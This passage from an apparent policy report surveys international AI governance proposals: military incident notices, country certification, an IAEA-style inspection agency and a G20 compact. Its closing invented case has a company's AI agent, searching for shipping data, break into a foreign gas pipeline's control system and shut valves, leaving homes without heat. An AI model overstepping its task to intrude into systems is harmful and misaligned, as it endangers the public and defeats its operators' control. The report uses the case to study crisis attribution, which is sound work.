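Those deletions matter for a testing body because testers would measure reliability and predictability, and investigators would need traceability after an accident. The final version also refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A treaty on that basis might offer little guidance on a peacetime collision between two patrol drones.

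On 21 November, governments gave experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia did not. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying a treaty is still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

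### What new powers could add

None of these agreements lets one state check another's military AI or requires states to report accidents. Several proposals would add such powers, though two mainly concern civilian AI.

| Proposal | Dispute it could prevent | Access it needs | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military testing practices and incident notices | A clash after a military system malfunctions | Test procedures and prompt facts about incidents | Rival armed forces and their political leaders |
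| Certification of whole countries | A trade dispute over lax or conflicting rules | Regulators' rules, staff and records | Chip exporters, large markets and each country that wants a certificate |
| An inspection agency | A threat to attack a suspected secret project | Data centres, chip registers and computing records | The United States, China and other states with large data centres |
| The Manchester Compact | A quarrel over an accident or a hidden risk | Developers' incident reports and risk assessments | All G20 governments, and developers in practice |

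#### Testing practices and incident notices

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed ways for rival militaries to avoid unwanted clashes. One was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles as such, keeping them out of certain areas, and being more open about how militaries test their systems.

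Suppose a crewless patrol boat from state A turns sharply towards a frigate from state B. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether someone in A ordered the turn or the software misread a wave. Without showing B any code, A could mark the boat so that the captain knows a machine may be steering, and A's navy could send a notice within minutes, which might stop the captain from firing.

The main objection, as with other early warnings, is that a guilty government would send the same notice as an innocent one. Some militaries may also take more risks with crewless boats if they can blame the software afterwards, though a navy that kept reporting malfunctions would soon lose credibility. The proposal is still the easiest of the four to accept, since it doesn't restrict either side's weapons and both sides gain from avoiding an accidental fight.

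Horowitz and Kahn later argued in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers should develop these measures through REAIM without waiting for the United States and China. That would help smaller armed forces learn to use AI safely, which Horowitz and Kahn think militaries want most, but it would not help an American captain who encounters a Chinese drone. Some American and Chinese experts discuss military AI unofficially in a dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, cites this dialogue as an example of good practice.

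#### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Inspectors would check whether a country's regulators have adequate rules and enforce them. Other countries would pass laws banning imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The aviation agency ICAO already audits national regulators in a similar way.

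*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Certified countries would require developers to tell the government before a very large training run, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and pass safety tests before release.

Certification could prevent some trade disputes, because a developer that satisfied its own regulator would have less to prove abroad. It might also give China a way to contest the American chip controls, by meeting published conditions. But a well-run Chinese regulator would not remove the American motive for those controls.

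A country that fails certification would also lose trade, so the scheme could itself cause disputes. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international organization would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One work that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a chip agreement led by the United States the same way. The 2023 proposal also covers only civilian AI, as its title makes clear.

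#### An inspection agency

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would share the benefits of AI and check that countries follow agreed safeguards. It could grow out of the Network, starting with evaluations and moving on to trial inspections of data centres. Belfield thinks such institutions might take decades to build.

The agency would address the fear that a rival is secretly training a dangerous model. That fear could lead to force under another proposal in Hatz's review, in which states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the AI infrastructure of any state that tried. A state that relied on such threats would badly need to know what its rival was building.

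Inspectors would have some advantages. Belfield points out that many of the steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the international nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A leading data centre in 2030 might use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and that much power use would be hard to hide.

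Inspectors might also be able to check whether chips are in use without learning anything about the model being trained. They could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run would not answer in time.

This depends on large training runs remaining necessary. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions weakens if better algorithms reduce the need for chips, or if developers can spread training over many smaller sites. Counting chips also shows little about how an army uses a model after training.

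The need for consent is an even greater obstacle. The IAEA must inspect civilian nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons, but it can inspect facilities in the five recognized nuclear powers only if they agree. An AI agency with the same powers could inspect a company in Seoul but would have no right to enter a Pentagon data centre. The US government has rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over AI, the Deccan Herald reported. Inspectors' findings can also alarm a rival state, as the IAEA's findings in Iran did.

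#### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a lighter arrangement on 30 November 2026. He wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under the compact, people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage risks, and the public would benefit from the technology (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

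Incident reports could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if they reach foreign governments. The announcement doesn't specify who would receive the reports or how soon, and it doesn't mention military AI. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may fill some of these gaps.

Independent checks also have a technical limit. In a letter to Burnham, the institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An expert could therefore confirm that a developer follows the best available practice, but not that the practice will work.

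The main objection is that the United States, the most important government, may refuse. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Under the American presidency, the G20 also produced a different AI text in September 2026, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which focuses on productivity and economic growth.

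G20 agreements depend on consensus and are not legally binding. Britain is also asking others for commitments that it has not yet put into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. Even so, the Compact would have one advantage over the Network, because China and Russia would take part in the talks.

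### An illustration: a pipeline closes

The following case is invented, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the reasoning works.

States A and B have a border dispute. A transport company in state A uses an AI agent to book cargo. One night in January, while looking for shipping data, the agent breaks into the control system of a gas pipeline in state B and closes several valves, and about 200,000 homes lose their heating.

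By morning, B's ministers know only that the commands came from A. They think there is a 60% chance that A's government ordered an attack. They will retaliate against A's power grid after 48 hours unless that figure falls below 30%.

#### With no shared body

A's government hears about the pipeline on the news and denies responsibility. It is telling the truth, but a guilty government would say the same, so B's estimate stays at 60%. The company has not yet noticed what its agent did. After 48 hours, B retaliates.

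Facts can realistically arrive this slowly. In late November 2026, an attack involving AI tools forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. The Associated Press reported the following week that the authorities still did not know who was responsible.

#### With a body that only publishes standards

Both states have now adopted a standard for recording what AI agents do. The company has a complete log, but nobody has to hand it over. A's government obtains the log and publishes it on the second day. A standard on access limits might have kept the agent out of the pipeline.

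B's experts can read the log easily, but they can't tell whether A has altered it. Suppose an innocent government would publish a convincing log in time in 80% of such cases, and a guilty government could fake one in 60%. B's estimate of the chance that this was an attack then falls only from 60% to 53%, and B still retaliates. The standard made an accident less likely but did little to settle the argument afterwards.

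#### With an alert line, a common format and a trusted team

Two hours after the valves close, B's duty officer contacts A's through the alert line. The message lists, in an agreed format, the time, the system affected, the harm, and the network addresses the commands came from. A's officer traces the addresses to the company and orders it to stop the agent and preserve the log.

Five hours into the crisis, A calls back and admits that one of its companies is responsible. Suppose an innocent government would make this admission 90% of the time, and a guilty one would make it 60% of the time as a cover story. B's estimate that A's government is guilty falls to 50%. The call alone is not enough to reassure B, but it has stopped the agent from doing more damage.

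Both governments approved a team of technical experts long before the incident. By the next afternoon, the team has found that the company's log matches records that B copied from the pipeline and has not shown to A. A match is hard to fake, because a forger in A would not know exactly what B had recorded. If the records would match in 80% of accidents and 10% of attacks, B's estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 50% to 11%. B asks for compensation and does not retaliate.

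If the records had not matched, B's estimate would have risen to 82%, and the team would have strengthened the case for retaliation. A trusted team makes a government's response more accurate, but not always milder.

#### The powers behind the good outcome

The alert line works in this example because other rules support it. A's law requires companies to keep logs and answer the government at once, even at night. The duty officers are allowed to speak to each other without waiting for a minister, and the experts are allowed to see both sides' records. None of this requires access to the model or regular inspections of data centres, so it would be much easier to agree on than an AI version of the IAEA.

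The deadlines would have to be short. A 24-hour deadline, which a planned British law would set for essential services to report serious cyberattacks, would use up half of the 48 hours B's ministers allowed. The officers would also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. In September, US officials announced plans for an incident line, which could help create that habit.

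The outcome would probably be worse if the agent belonged to A's army. The army might have put it in the pipeline's computers to prepare for a possible war, and never meant it to close the valves. A could then prove that the closure was an accident only by admitting that it had been preparing to sabotage the pipeline. A's duty officer might not even know that the agent existed. A civilian body could not get the logs. An agreement between the two armed forces would help only if A considered the admission less dangerous than B's retaliation.
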